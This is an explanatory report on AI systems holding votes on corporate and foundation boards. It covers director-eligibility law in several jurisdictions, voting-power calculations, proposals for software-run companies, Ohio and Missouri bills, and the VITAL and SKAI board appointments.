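# Should AI systems be barred from voting on corporate and foundation boards, and what has been tried?

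## What does a board vote do, and what would it mean to give one to an AI system?

An AI board member is an AI system with a named place on an organisation's governing board, usually without a vote. A Hong Kong venture capital firm announced in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL would join its board, and in 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave voting rights to a system called SKAI. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, also lists a non-voting observer at an Abu Dhabi holding company and a virtual adviser at an Australian real estate institute. Whether to bar such systems from voting depends partly on what a vote gives its holder.

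### What boards decide

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. The shareholders periodically elect a board of directors, which is responsible for all but the most fundamental decisions (Möslein, *Robots in the Boardroom*). The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). Managers run the business from day to day, but the board keeps ultimate responsibility. The Delaware courts, whose rulings govern many large American companies, treat this as one of the most basic tenets of corporate law.

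A foundation has no shareholders, so no owners elect or remove its board. Depending on the founding document, board members (often called trustees) choose their own successors, or an outside body appoints them. They must also serve the founder's purpose. A company's directors may leave an unprofitable line of business for a better one, but the trustees of a cancer research fund cannot switch to supporting opera by majority vote alone.

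Public officials provide some of the oversight for non-profits that shareholders provide for companies. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to teaching slides by Gadinis (2026). If an AI system voted badly on a foundation's board, there would be no shareholders to remove it.

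### How a resolution passes

Directors act together by passing resolutions. A resolution is valid only if enough directors attend (the quorum) and enough of those present vote yes. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of all the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can then act for the whole board, unless the company's own rules require more. A company may lower its quorum, but not below one third of the directors.

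A few directors can act for a whole board, but only if a quorum is present. *The case of the insufficient majority*, a note on California law, gives the example of a seven-seat board with four directors at a meeting. Three of them can pass most motions, but they cannot set up a committee, because that takes a majority of all seven. At Applied Energetics, an American company, the last remaining director of a three-seat board issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware courts held that he could not validly do either, because the company's bylaws required a majority of the three to be present.

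The number of seats therefore matters as well as the number of votes. If an AI system joined a five-member board as a sixth director, Delaware's default quorum would rise from three to four, and a motion would need four yes votes instead of three with every director present.

### What a director has that an adviser lacks

The clearest difference between a director and an adviser is that a director's vote counts toward the board's decision. An adviser can argue and warn, but Schuett and colleagues observe that an ethics board, for example, usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

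A director also has a right to information, which generally covers board papers and the company records the role requires. An adviser sees what the board chooses to share. Even directors know less than this right suggests, because many work part-time and rely on information from the managers they are supposed to oversee. Bana and Julka hope that AI tools will reduce this dependence by letting directors check reports against outside data. But Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, point out that a chief executive who gets private advice from an AI system needs the directors' advice less, and so has less reason to tell them things.

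Directors also have personal duties, which lawyers call fiduciary duties. They must act with care, which includes being properly informed, and with loyalty to the organisation rather than to private interests. Langenbucher (2024), in *Ownership and Trust*, describes a kind of exchange in which board members must fully own their decisions and courts, in return, do not second-guess their business judgement. This protection has conditions, and her 2024 blog post of the same title adds that boards must evaluate and double-check the information they receive. *The Board Monitoring Function*, a paper on boards as monitors of large public companies, concludes that individual directors remain responsible for the board's final decisions even when AI has helped with them.

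An organisation can count an AI system's answer in the tally and load the board papers into the system, but giving it a director's duties is much harder. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, notes that legal rules have so far rested on the assumption that they regulate human behaviour. Möslein makes the same point about the duty to act honestly and in good faith, which depends on human beliefs and incentives. Unless lawmakers found some substitute, an AI system with a vote would hold a director's power without the obligations that normally come with it.

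### From tool to sole decision-maker

Most of the roles an AI system can have on a board do not include a vote. In the most limited role, a single director uses the system as a tool, for example to compare this quarter's management report with the last ten, and the other directors may never see the output. As an adviser, the system presents forecasts, objections or options to the whole board. As an observer, it has a standing place at meetings and may speak, but it cannot vote.

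A voting member's answer counts toward the decision. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement with 20 English teachers in ten groups. In each group, two teachers and an AI system ranked three student essays, with each place decided by majority vote. A trained model supplied the system's scores and explanations, while a hidden human operator followed fixed rules to control when it asked and answered questions. The system's vote counted as much as a teacher's. The teachers valued its opinion, but it played a secondary part because it could not follow the discussion or respond to what the others had said. Current language models converse far better, so they may not have this problem, but an equal vote may still not give them equal influence.

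The holder of a veto can block a decision that the other members would have approved. VITAL seems to have worked this way in practice, although Möslein reports that its fellow board members treated it as an observer. *Learning to Love the Bot* (Kahn, 2019) reports that the firm's managing partner described the algorithm as mostly a veto mechanism, and that the firm did not invest if VITAL found red flags.

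In the most extreme case, an AI system decides alone. The legal scholar Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects "fused boards", in which software takes over the roles of several human directors. He reasons that companies have boards with many members because groups decide better than individuals, so they will no longer need such boards once a single system can reproduce that benefit and work faster. He offers this as a thought experiment, and it depends on machines matching people at judgement as well as at routine administration, which the sceptics he cites deny.

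Petrin also has a simpler division into three roles. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, people keep every decision when the AI is "assisted" and only makes suggestions, decide jointly with it when it is "advisory", and give up the decision altogether when it is "autonomous". Petrin's advisory AI could therefore be a voting member, although an adviser in the ordinary sense has no decision rights. An AI system in an advisory-only role, by contrast, may inform or challenge the board but cannot vote, veto, sign or instruct. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* uses the same three levels, but at the middle one the directors may decide by themselves or jointly with the system. A company that announces an "advisory" AI may therefore mean a system with or without a vote.

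Petrin's *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019) argues that the step from AI that suggests expert decisions to AI that makes them is not insurmountable. That may be true of the engineering, but it is a large step for the other board members.

### How much power a vote carries

Suppose a board has six voting members, five humans and one AI system. All six attend, and each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. The chair has no casting vote. A member is decisive if changing that member's vote alone would change the result.

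If a motion needs four votes on a six-member board, a member is decisive when exactly three of the other five vote yes. Those five can vote in 32 ways, 10 of which have exactly three yes votes. Every member, human or AI, is therefore decisive in 31% of those combinations.

If the AI system instead has a veto, a motion needs the votes of three of the five humans plus the system's consent. The system is decisive whenever at least three humans are in favour, which happens in 16 of 32 cases. A human is decisive only when the system consents (one chance in two) and the other four humans split two against two (six chances in 16), a combined chance of about 19%.

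If the AI system only advises, the motion needs votes from three of the five humans to pass. Each human's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time, and the system is never formally decisive.

| Rule | AI system decisive | Each human decisive | Motions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six votes | 31% | 31% | 34% |
| Three of five humans, plus the AI system's consent | 50% | 19% | 25% |
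| Three of five humans, AI system advises | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

The last column shows that adding a sixth voter makes motions harder to pass, because three votes are no longer enough. Compared with the original board of five, the AI system's vote works as a weak veto. It can block a motion that the humans favour by three to two, but not one with four human votes, which a full veto could also block. Nor can the AI system's vote make a motion pass when only two humans support it.

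If the AI system replaces a human on a board of five rather than joining as a sixth member, three votes are still enough to pass a motion. The AI system's vote is then decisive in 37.5% of cases, and it can carry a motion that only two of the four remaining humans support. A veto would not give it that power, because a veto can only stop the organisation from acting, not commit it to anything.

These assumptions are crude, and the even odds are probably the worst of them. If each human instead votes yes nine times in ten, as might happen on a board that approves most of what management proposes, an AI system with one vote in six is decisive in only 7% of cases, because the humans rarely split three to two. With a veto it is decisive in 99%, because a human majority supports almost every motion and the system could block any of them. The assumption that the votes are independent is also doubtful,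 because directors listen to one another. They also listen to advisers, so the zero for an advisory system measures its formal power but not any influence it has on how the humans vote.

A veto can decide the outcome more often than a vote does, although it cannot make a motion pass, and the gap widens as the humans agree more. If a rule barred AI systems from voting but not from holding a veto, an AI system could still block nearly everything the board wanted to do.

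## Does the law already bar AI systems from being directors?

An AI system cannot lawfully be a company director in Delaware, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Germany or Sweden, and Kazakhstan's general company law appears to rule it out too. None of these laws mentions AI, but they require a director to be a natural person (a human being) or at least a legal person (which can include a company), and software is neither. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that current American law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own.

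The ordinary law on who may be a director already keeps AI systems out. Romanova (2025), in *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods*, writes that autonomous AI systems in company management operate practically in a legal vacuum because no country has passed rules for them, but that is true at most of rules written specifically for AI.

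### Who may sit on a company's board

Delaware has the simplest rule. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires each board member to be "a natural person", meaning a human. Only directors can sit on the board's committees, so an AI system cannot be a voting committee member either. A company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) may give one director more votes than another, but it cannot make a non-human a director.

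Section 141(a) may leave a gap, because it lets the certificate transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons" without specifying "natural" persons. A certificate could not name an AI system, which is not a person of any kind, but it could perhaps name a company that uses software to make its decisions. It is far from certain that a court would accept this.

In a German stock corporation, a management board runs the company and a supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Under section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act, in the translation at LawEuro, only a natural person with full legal capacity may join the management board. The Act sets the same condition for the supervisory board, and the law on private limited companies sets it for their directors in *§ 6 Directors*. A German company therefore cannot give a seat to another company or an AI system.

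Sweden's Companies Act also excludes legal entities from the board. Other parts of Swedish law assume that members are humans with a residence and money of their own, which software does not have. Wårdman and Frykenholt (2025) explain in *Joint Ventures 2025* that at least half the ordinary members must live in the European Economic Area unless the authorities grant an exemption, and that directors who cause damage intentionally or negligently may have to pay for it.

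In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be human, although Bana and Julka cite the country to illustrate the rule that directors must be natural persons. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* confirm that any legal person, including a company or a firm, can fill the other seats. Before that Act, the law did not restrict companies from serving as directors, according to a law-blog post from the University of Oxford (2017).

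Parliament voted in 2015 to tighten the rule. A new section 156A would require every director to be a natural person, make any other appointment void, and make it an offence to attempt one. Ministers could still allow exceptions by regulation. But by August 2026 the section was in force only for specified purposes, so the older rule still applied. Once section 156A takes full effect, companies that already hold board seats will lose them after 12 months unless an exception covers them.

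None of this lets an AI system sit on a British board, because even the older rule requires the other directors to be persons. But it does mean a company could hold a seat and let software decide how to vote.

In Hong Kong, public companies, companies limited by guarantee (a common form for non-profits) and private companies in the same group as a listed company may not have a corporate director. Other private companies need at least one human director. According to the Hong Kong Companies Registry's *corporate directorship*, the registrar can order a company to appoint a human director, and disobeying carries a fine of HK$100,000, plus HK$2,000 for each further day.

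VITAL could not have been a director under either rule. Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (2024), says that Hong Kong law did not permit VITAL's board membership. She also suggests that countries which allow legal entities on boards could, at least in principle, admit AI members. But those countries admit companies, so an AI system would first have to become a legal person or act through one.

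Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also allows only natural persons to sit on boards. That is hard to reconcile with SKAI's vote, and a Kazakh regulator has objected to the appointment. But Samruk-Kazyna has its own statute, so the general law alone may not determine whether the appointment is legal.

| Place | Must every director be human? | Can a company be a director? | Can an AI system be a director? |
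|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Sweden | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No, at least one | Yes, beside a human director | No |
| Hong Kong, public, guarantee and listed-group companies | Yes | No | No |
| Hong Kong, other private companies | No, at least one | Yes, beside a human director | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, under the general law | No, under the general law | No, under the general law |

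If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, they still could not be directors in Delaware or Germany, where every director must be a natural person. In the United Kingdom, the rule now in force requires only that at least one director be a natural person, so an AI system with legal personality might be eligible for the other seats.

### What happens if a board counts the vote anyway

A company can announce that its AI system votes, and record the votes, whether or not the law allows the system to be a director. But the minutes may then give the wrong result. Suppose a board has four human directors and treats an AI system as a fifth. The minutes show a motion passing by three votes to two, with the system in the majority. If the system is not legally a director, the vote is tied at two each, and the motion has failed unless the chair has a casting vote.

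Counting an AI system's vote can also lead a board to treat a motion as failed when it legally passed. On the board of five humans and one AI system described earlier, three humans support a motion, and the other two and the system oppose it. The minutes show a tie, so the board drops the plan, even though in law the motion passed by three votes to two.

Under section 161 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, the acts of a person acting as a director are valid even if someone later discovers a defect in the appointment. This probably would not validate an AI system's acts as a director, because the system is not a person and the board would have known from the start that it had appointed software.

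### Foundations and charities

The rules for foundations are less uniform and, in one respect, looser. Sweden's Foundations Act allows a foundation to be managed either by a board of individuals or by a legal entity, such as a university or a bank, whose own decision-makers act on its behalf. An AI system could not be a board member or the administering entity. A university that administers a research fund could still use AI to rank grant applications, subject to the rules on how the university makes its own decisions.

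Many Delaware non-profits are nonstock corporations, which have members instead of shareholders. Section 141 of the Delaware Code, including its requirement that directors be human, applies to them by default. But section 141(j) lets a nonstock corporation's certificate of incorporation provide for management "in a manner different from that provided in this section". On the wording alone, the human-director requirement looks optional for these non-profits, although it is mandatory for ordinary Delaware companies.

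Relying on that wording would be rash. The charity would still be constrained by its purposes and the attorney general's oversight, and a court might well refuse to read a clause about flexible management as permission to have no human managers.

In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 defines charity trustees as the persons who have general control and management of a charity's administration, whatever their title. A company can be a trustee, but an AI system cannot because it is not a person. People who controlled a charity through an AI system might legally be its trustees even if they never joined the board.

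### What a board may hand over

If an AI system can't be a director, a board might try to delegate the decision to it instead. Boards routinely delegate, and section 141(a) permits this by requiring only that a company be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Wårdman and Frykenholt describe the Swedish rule, which lets the board leave day-to-day business to a managing director.

Some decisions have to stay with the directors. In Delaware, even a committee of only directors cannot change the bylaws, or approve or recommend a merger that by statute requires a shareholder vote. If a Swedish company's equity falls below half its share capital, the board must draw up a special balance sheet and, if that confirms the shortfall, call a shareholders' meeting on whether to liquidate. Directors who ignore this can become personally liable for debts the company takes on afterwards. Under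 the German statute (reproduced by ZAAR, a labour-law centre in Munich), the management board runs the company on its own responsibility.

Bana and Julka distinguish decision support from decision-making authority. An AI system may analyse data and identify risks, but the directors must keep the final say, and most legal systems do not let them transfer core management powers to software. In practice, the distinction depends on how much the board has already decided. A board that sets a currency-hedging policy, caps each trade at $1 million and tells the finance director to supervise the software has kept control of the policy. But if the board has the software choose which companies to buy and promises to sign every deal it picks, it has given up the decision.

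Delaware law allows one arrangement that comes closer to giving an AI system a vote. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, and section 141(f) lets a consent take effect when a future event happens within 60 days. The directors could therefore all consent to selling a subsidiary if a forecasting model's estimate of next year's sales drops below $20 million. The model's output would trigger the sale, but the directors would have chosen the sale and the threshold, and any of them could revoke their consent before it took effect.

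A standing promise to follow the system is different, because nobody knows in advance what it will recommend. Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but makes an exception for conduct the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders who wanted directors to defer to an AI system could therefore try to write that into the articles. The directors would still owe their other duties, including the duty of care, and would have trouble defending a decision they knew was harmful.

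### When AI output counts as expert advice

Under section 141(e), a Delaware director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers material from any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence.

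An AI system does not clearly fit this list, because it is not an officer or an employee, and the outside expert must be a "person". If a finance director uses AI to produce a forecast, checks it and presents it to the board, the directors are relying on an officer's report, and the protection should apply. The same goes for a valuation firm that uses AI and signs its own report. A director who types a question into a chatbot during the meeting and votes on the answer has a much weaker claim to the protection.

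Bana and Julka report that some legal scholars would have boards treat AI output much like the advice of an outside human expert. The comparison is useful because directors can then ask who chose the system, how well it has performed on similar questions and whether this question is within its competence. But a human expert can explain how she reached her view, has a professional reputation and may be liable for bad advice. Bana and Julka accept that boards have to allow for these differences, though they do not think a system must be fully explainable before a board can use it.

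The safest course is for a named person to take responsibility for the AI system's output before it reaches the board. That solves the problem with the word "person" in the Delaware statute and gives the directors somebody to question. The directors still need to use their own judgment, because the statute protects only reliance in good faith. A director who had good reason to believe the output was wrong would struggle to claim that protection.

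### If the directors always obey

Human directors may hold every vote and still do whatever an AI system recommends. Company law already deals with boards that obey an outsider, as long as the outsider is a person. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. A shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow.

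An AI system cannot be a shadow director, but its operator might be. A draft bill from the Hong Kong Companies Registry defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors, or a majority of them, are accustomed to act on. Advice given in a professional capacity does not count.

The easiest case is a founder who has left the board but still writes the system's instructions. If she tells it to favour deals with her other company, and the directors approve nearly every deal it recommends, she is in effect giving them orders through the software. At the other extreme, a firm that sells the same general-purpose model to thousands of customers has no view on whether a particular company should build a factory, and that company's directors are not following the firm's instructions in any ordinary sense.

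The statutory wording does not settle the cases in between, such as one where a supplier builds a system for one board, sets its objectives and keeps adjusting them while the directors follow the system's recommendations month after month. The supplier would say that it gave professional advice. A claimant would answer that nobody at the supplier considered the company's problems and advised on them, and that the supplier had only designed a machine for the directors to obey.

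A veto like VITAL's is even harder to fit into the definition of a shadow director. According to Kole, the board had agreed to require the software's corroboration, so nobody instructed the directors to reject a deal that lacked it. They were following their own rule, which they could have repealed at the next meeting. The law would therefore probably apply more readily to an operator who steers a board than to one whose system only blocks its decisions.

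Charltons' *New Companies Ordinance* explains that Hong Kong's statutory duty of care applies equally to shadow directors, so an operator who qualifies as one owes it too. The standard combines the skill reasonably expected of someone in that role with the knowledge the person actually has. An operator who knew that the model regularly overvalued property companies could not defend themselves by arguing that an ordinary director wouldn't have known.

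A company that acts as the named director for an AI system faces a similar risk. Where the law forbids corporate directors, the Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Companies Bill* makes the appointment void, so the company would gain no lawful vote, but it remains liable if it purports to act as a director.

### The company run by software

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around the natural-person rule in 2014, and Lynn LoPucki developed it in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). The proposal uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business that needs no board of directors. An LLC's owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint managers, and they set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

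The route has four steps:

1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement says that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers money and other assets to the company, including whatever the software needs to keep running.
4. The founder withdraws, and nobody takes her place.

If this works, the LLC is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its operating agreement still binds it to the software's decisions. The software controls the LLC much as a sole owner would, but is not itself a legal person.

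The argument has consequences for boards, although neither writer was mainly concerned with them. A software-run LLC could not be a director of a Delaware corporation or sit on a German board, but it could own shares and vote in the election of human directors. In the United Kingdom, it could apparently take a board seat beside one human director if British law recognised it as a legal person. It might also count as a "person" to whom a Delaware corporation's certificate can give the board's powers. In each case, an AI system would exercise binding authority through a company without being a director itself.

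The most obvious objection to the fourth step is that many American LLC statutes dissolve a company that goes without members for a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern answers that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Another suggestion is to found two such companies that own each other, so that each has a member. Both answers depend on a court reading the statute literally in a situation its drafters almost certainly never considered. A judge could instead decide that a company with no human behind it is a sham.

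There is also the practical objection that the company needs a bank account, computing power and someone to renew its contracts, and banks ask which humans own or control their customers. A founder who stays to answer the banks' questions starts to look like the person in charge, and may be liable as such.

LoPucki thought the route was open and dangerous. He argued that software-run companies would do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because companies can move to another jurisdiction and governments compete to attract them. This worry applies less to board seats, since a company that moves its registration to Delaware has to accept Delaware's rule on directors.

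The University of Oxford post supports a less radical version of the same idea. Its author has proposed, with Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago, "board service providers", companies that would serve on a client's board or replace it. He objects to rules requiring directors to be natural persons because they prevent companies from trying this. A provider could use AI heavily and would still have owners, staff and assets that a court could reach, whereas the memberless LLC is designed to do without them.

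### The EU AI Act and the American bills

The European Union's AI Act has no rule on who may sit on a board. It regulates AI systems largely by use, and its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not board decisions as such. A system that advises directors on a merger would normally fall outside the list. One that screens candidates for chief executive might count as recruitment software, which would make it subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Bana and Julka mention the Act mainly in connection with AI literacy, the basic understanding directors need to question a system's output.

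American state legislators have been more direct. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) says that an AI system may not be appointed or serve as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and that any such appointment is void. The words "manager" and "any legal entity" would extend the bar beyond corporations to at least some versions of the software-run LLC.

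The bill would also make it harder for the founder of such a company to escape liability. It counts anyone who "creates" or "controls" an AI system as its owner, and holds the owner or user responsible for harm the system causes, including through its recommendations. A claimant could pursue the people behind a company if they had deliberately given it too little money to pay for damage or used its structure to deflect liability.

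The Ohio bill's effect on an AI system with a veto is less clear. A system that can block every investment is not called a director, so a court would have to decide whether its role was "similar". An AI observer that only speaks would probably be allowed. The House committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025), but had not sent it to the full House by April 2026.

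Missouri came somewhat closer to passing a law. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* used almost the same words about officers and directors, and added that any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system would be void. LegiList's *Creates provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar ban in a Senate bill, SB 1474. Government Technology reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Nicola, had moved language from it into a combined AI bill.

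The Missouri Senate passed SB 1012, an AI bill whose text Nicola had offered, on 6 May 2026. Six days later a House committee voted against it, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2025). The House and Senate proposals all died when the session ended.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted broader bans on AI personhood. These laws stop judges from recognising an AI system as a legal person, but AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation. The article suggests that somebody might set up a company run by AI agents and see what happens. Where the law requires every director to be human, that company would still need a human board, and the test would be whether the directors did more than approve the AI agents' decisions.

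## What happened when organisations gave an AI system a vote?

Two organisations have announced that an AI system would vote on their board: the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures in 2014, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, in 2025. Neither seems to have reported a decision in which the system's vote changed the outcome. But the venture firm said it made no investment without its algorithm's approval, which is a much bigger power than one vote. The Kazakh fund has said both that its system votes and that only the humans' votes have legal force.

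### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures said that it had made an algorithm an equal member of its board, according to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). The algorithm was called VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. The firm made early investments in biotechnology companies, especially those working on ageing and regenerative medicine. The board's human members were five wealthy partners, whom the firm did not name, and Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* counted VITAL as the sixth member.

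VITAL's task was to help the firm decide whether to invest in a company. It scanned data on the company's finances, clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds, and used historical records to predict whether the company would succeed. The partners might begin with an idea of the type of company they wanted. VITAL then produced an analysis, which the partners discussed before deciding.

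The software did not speak in the meetings. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the senior partner who headed the board, told Governance Intelligence that the partners could ask it the crucial questions and get proper answers, although its language was still some way from normal speech. According to Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*, when a reporter asked him whether a group of humans and one computer would sit around a table, he answered "don't take it literally".

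Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". The firm's long-term goal was software that could allocate a portfolio by itself.

Before the firm announced VITAL's board seat, the system had helped it approve two investments. One was in Insilico Medicine, which develops computer-assisted methods of drug discovery. The other was in Pathway Pharmaceuticals, which uses software to select and rate cancer therapies for individual patients. Because of their timing, these decisions show VITAL working as an analytical tool rather than a board member. They are also a poor test of its judgement, because there were only two and the companies were partners, so one's success may have depended on the other's.

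### Whether VITAL had a vote or a veto

The press disagreed about what power VITAL had in 2014. Business Insider reported that it voted on investments like the other members. Gizmodo reported that it would eventually get an equal vote, which implies that it did not have one yet. Kaminskiy explained that "equal member" meant the partners would treat VITAL's analysis as probably the most important opinion they had.

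In 2019 the managing partner of Deep Knowledge Ventures called VITAL mostly a veto mechanism. Pugh (2019), in the Slate article *Why Not Appoint an Algorithm to Your Corporate Board?*, reports that the firm did not make any investment that the algorithm had not approved. With one vote in six, VITAL could not have blocked an investment that four partners supported. Under the rule Pugh describes, even all five partners could not invest against its advice unless they first dropped the rule. Either the partners gave VITAL more power after 2014, or the early descriptions of an equal vote were inaccurate.

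None of this made VITAL a director, because Hong Kong company law does not provide for a director that is not a person. That is consistent with Möslein's report that the other members treated it as an observer, but "observer" describes how the board behaved and is not a legal office. A board can invite anyone to attend and listen. Still, a rejection by VITAL had the same effect on a start-up seeking the firm's money whether or not the software was legally on the board.

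### The claim that VITAL kept the firm out of bad investments

Deep Knowledge Ventures said its rule had helped it remove some kinds of bias and stay out of "overhyped" companies. Landenberger (2019) writes in *At the crossroads of people and technology* that the firm also credited VITAL with making better decisions than the board's human members. Nobody outside the firm appears to have checked either claim.

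To show that VITAL did better than chance, the firm would need to show that the companies VITAL rejected failed more often than the ones it approved. A list of rejected companies that later failed is not enough, because tossing a coin would also produce one. If 80 of 100 start-ups were going to fail and the firm tossed a coin for each, it would reject about 50, of which about 40 would fail. To compare VITAL with the partners, the firm would also need a record of what they would have chosen before they saw the analysis.

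There was also some reason to suspect a publicity stunt. Gizmodo wrote that the appointment was probably an attempt to attract media attention, though a real trend might follow. The firm announced the appointment together with news that Aging Analytics UK was launching VITAL. Aging Analytics was a new business that sold market intelligence on regenerative medicine to pension funds, insurers and governments. Most of the press named it as VITAL's developer, but Governance Intelligence reported that it licensed the software from a Moscow research centre co-founded by Kaminskiy, who headed the board that appointed VITAL.

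This makes the firm's praise of VITAL weak evidence, but it does not show that VITAL was useless, since a firm can seek publicity for a tool it really uses. The firm was still praising VITAL in August 2019, five years after the appointment, but it is unclear what the firm did with the system after that.

### Other reported votes

Pugh wrote in 2019 that Deep Knowledge Ventures seemed to be the only firm to have put an algorithm on its board. Tieto, a Finnish software company, had reportedly given a vote to a system called Alicia T in 2016, but on a management team. Such a vote is legally much easier to arrange because the rules on who may be a director do not apply to managers' meetings. It therefore provides little evidence of how a board would cope with a voting AI system.

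Some boards may have done the same without announcing it. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon".

Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a company that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If a board is split three to three and one director changes sides because the group agreed to let the software decide, the minutes will show a human majority of four to two, even though the software in effect cast the deciding vote.

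### How Samruk-Kazyna built and appointed SKAI

The Kazakh government is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board. On 25 September 2025 the government removed one director, leaving six, according to a Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice, *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) became the seventh member when it was elected the next day, a date given in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report.

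Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced the appointment a week later and called SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that technology and people were starting to make decisions together. The fund said it aimed to make governance more transparent and help the board make better-informed decisions.

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The fund loaded it with regulatory documents, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio, and is not connected to the open internet. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's head of digitalisation, explained in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a report by the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ, that the system produces a conclusion on each agenda item and then votes based on it.

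An independent director normally has no close ties to the company's managers or main owner. SKAI has no salary, career or shares to protect, so it may well be freer of personal interest than a human. But Kazakhstan's AI ministry owns the underlying model, a portfolio company owns the hardware, and the fund supplied the documents. Together, the government and the fund control nearly everything that could affect how SKAI votes.

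The fund does not count SKAI as independent in its formal reporting. The *Board of Directors* chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report lists eight board members. Four are independent, all of them human, and SKAI is listed only as a member. SKAI does not sit on the audit committee, which is open only to independent directors with knowledge and practical experience of fields such as accounting and risk management.

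The fund also uses the name SKAI for tools other than the board member. PrimeMinister.kz's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes a platform that collects production and financial figures from the fund's companies, and planned assistants for seven areas, including procurement, finance and legal support. If the fund reports that SKAI has saved money or time, the savings may have come from one of these tools rather than from the board member.

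### SKAI's first meeting

SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025. The main item was the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The directors heard about a new solar plant, gas pipelines and a railway line, and asked the managers how projects were performing.

SKAI reportedly presented figures on purchases from Kazakh producers, which had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge in the same period of 2024 to 721 billion. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its procurement plan for the year, partly because of a deal to buy locomotives from a factory in Kazakhstan.

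The financial figures are consistent with each other, but the contract figures look wrong. The fund reported 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. That would be a seventeenfold increase in contracts with slightly fewer producers. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, unless the fund changed how it counted. If there is a mistake, it is unclear whether SKAI or the writer of the press release made it.

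At the end of the meeting, the board told the managers to finish infrastructure projects on time and to do more for domestic producers. Birchall reports that Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items", but the fund's account gives no vote tallies and does not connect any instruction with SKAI's advice. The account mostly describes a progress review, so there may have been little for anyone to vote against.

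### The voting record

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to the annual report. The fund explains absences only with a general note that members missed meetings for "objective reasons".

Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee votes, in which directors vote without gathering. Some of SKAI's seven meetings must have been of this kind. The report lists three meetings for Yerbolat Dossayev, a presidential official who joined the board on 20 December, and he missed all of them. Three of SKAI's seven meetings must therefore have fallen in the last twelve days of the year. The fund has not explained how SKAI votes in an absentee ballot, or who enters its vote.

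Ospanov gave the only summary of SKAI's votes at a government briefing in January 2026. He said that each meeting had three to seven items, which would put the total for six meetings between 18 and 42. He also said that SKAI, like the other board members, had voted for practically all of them.

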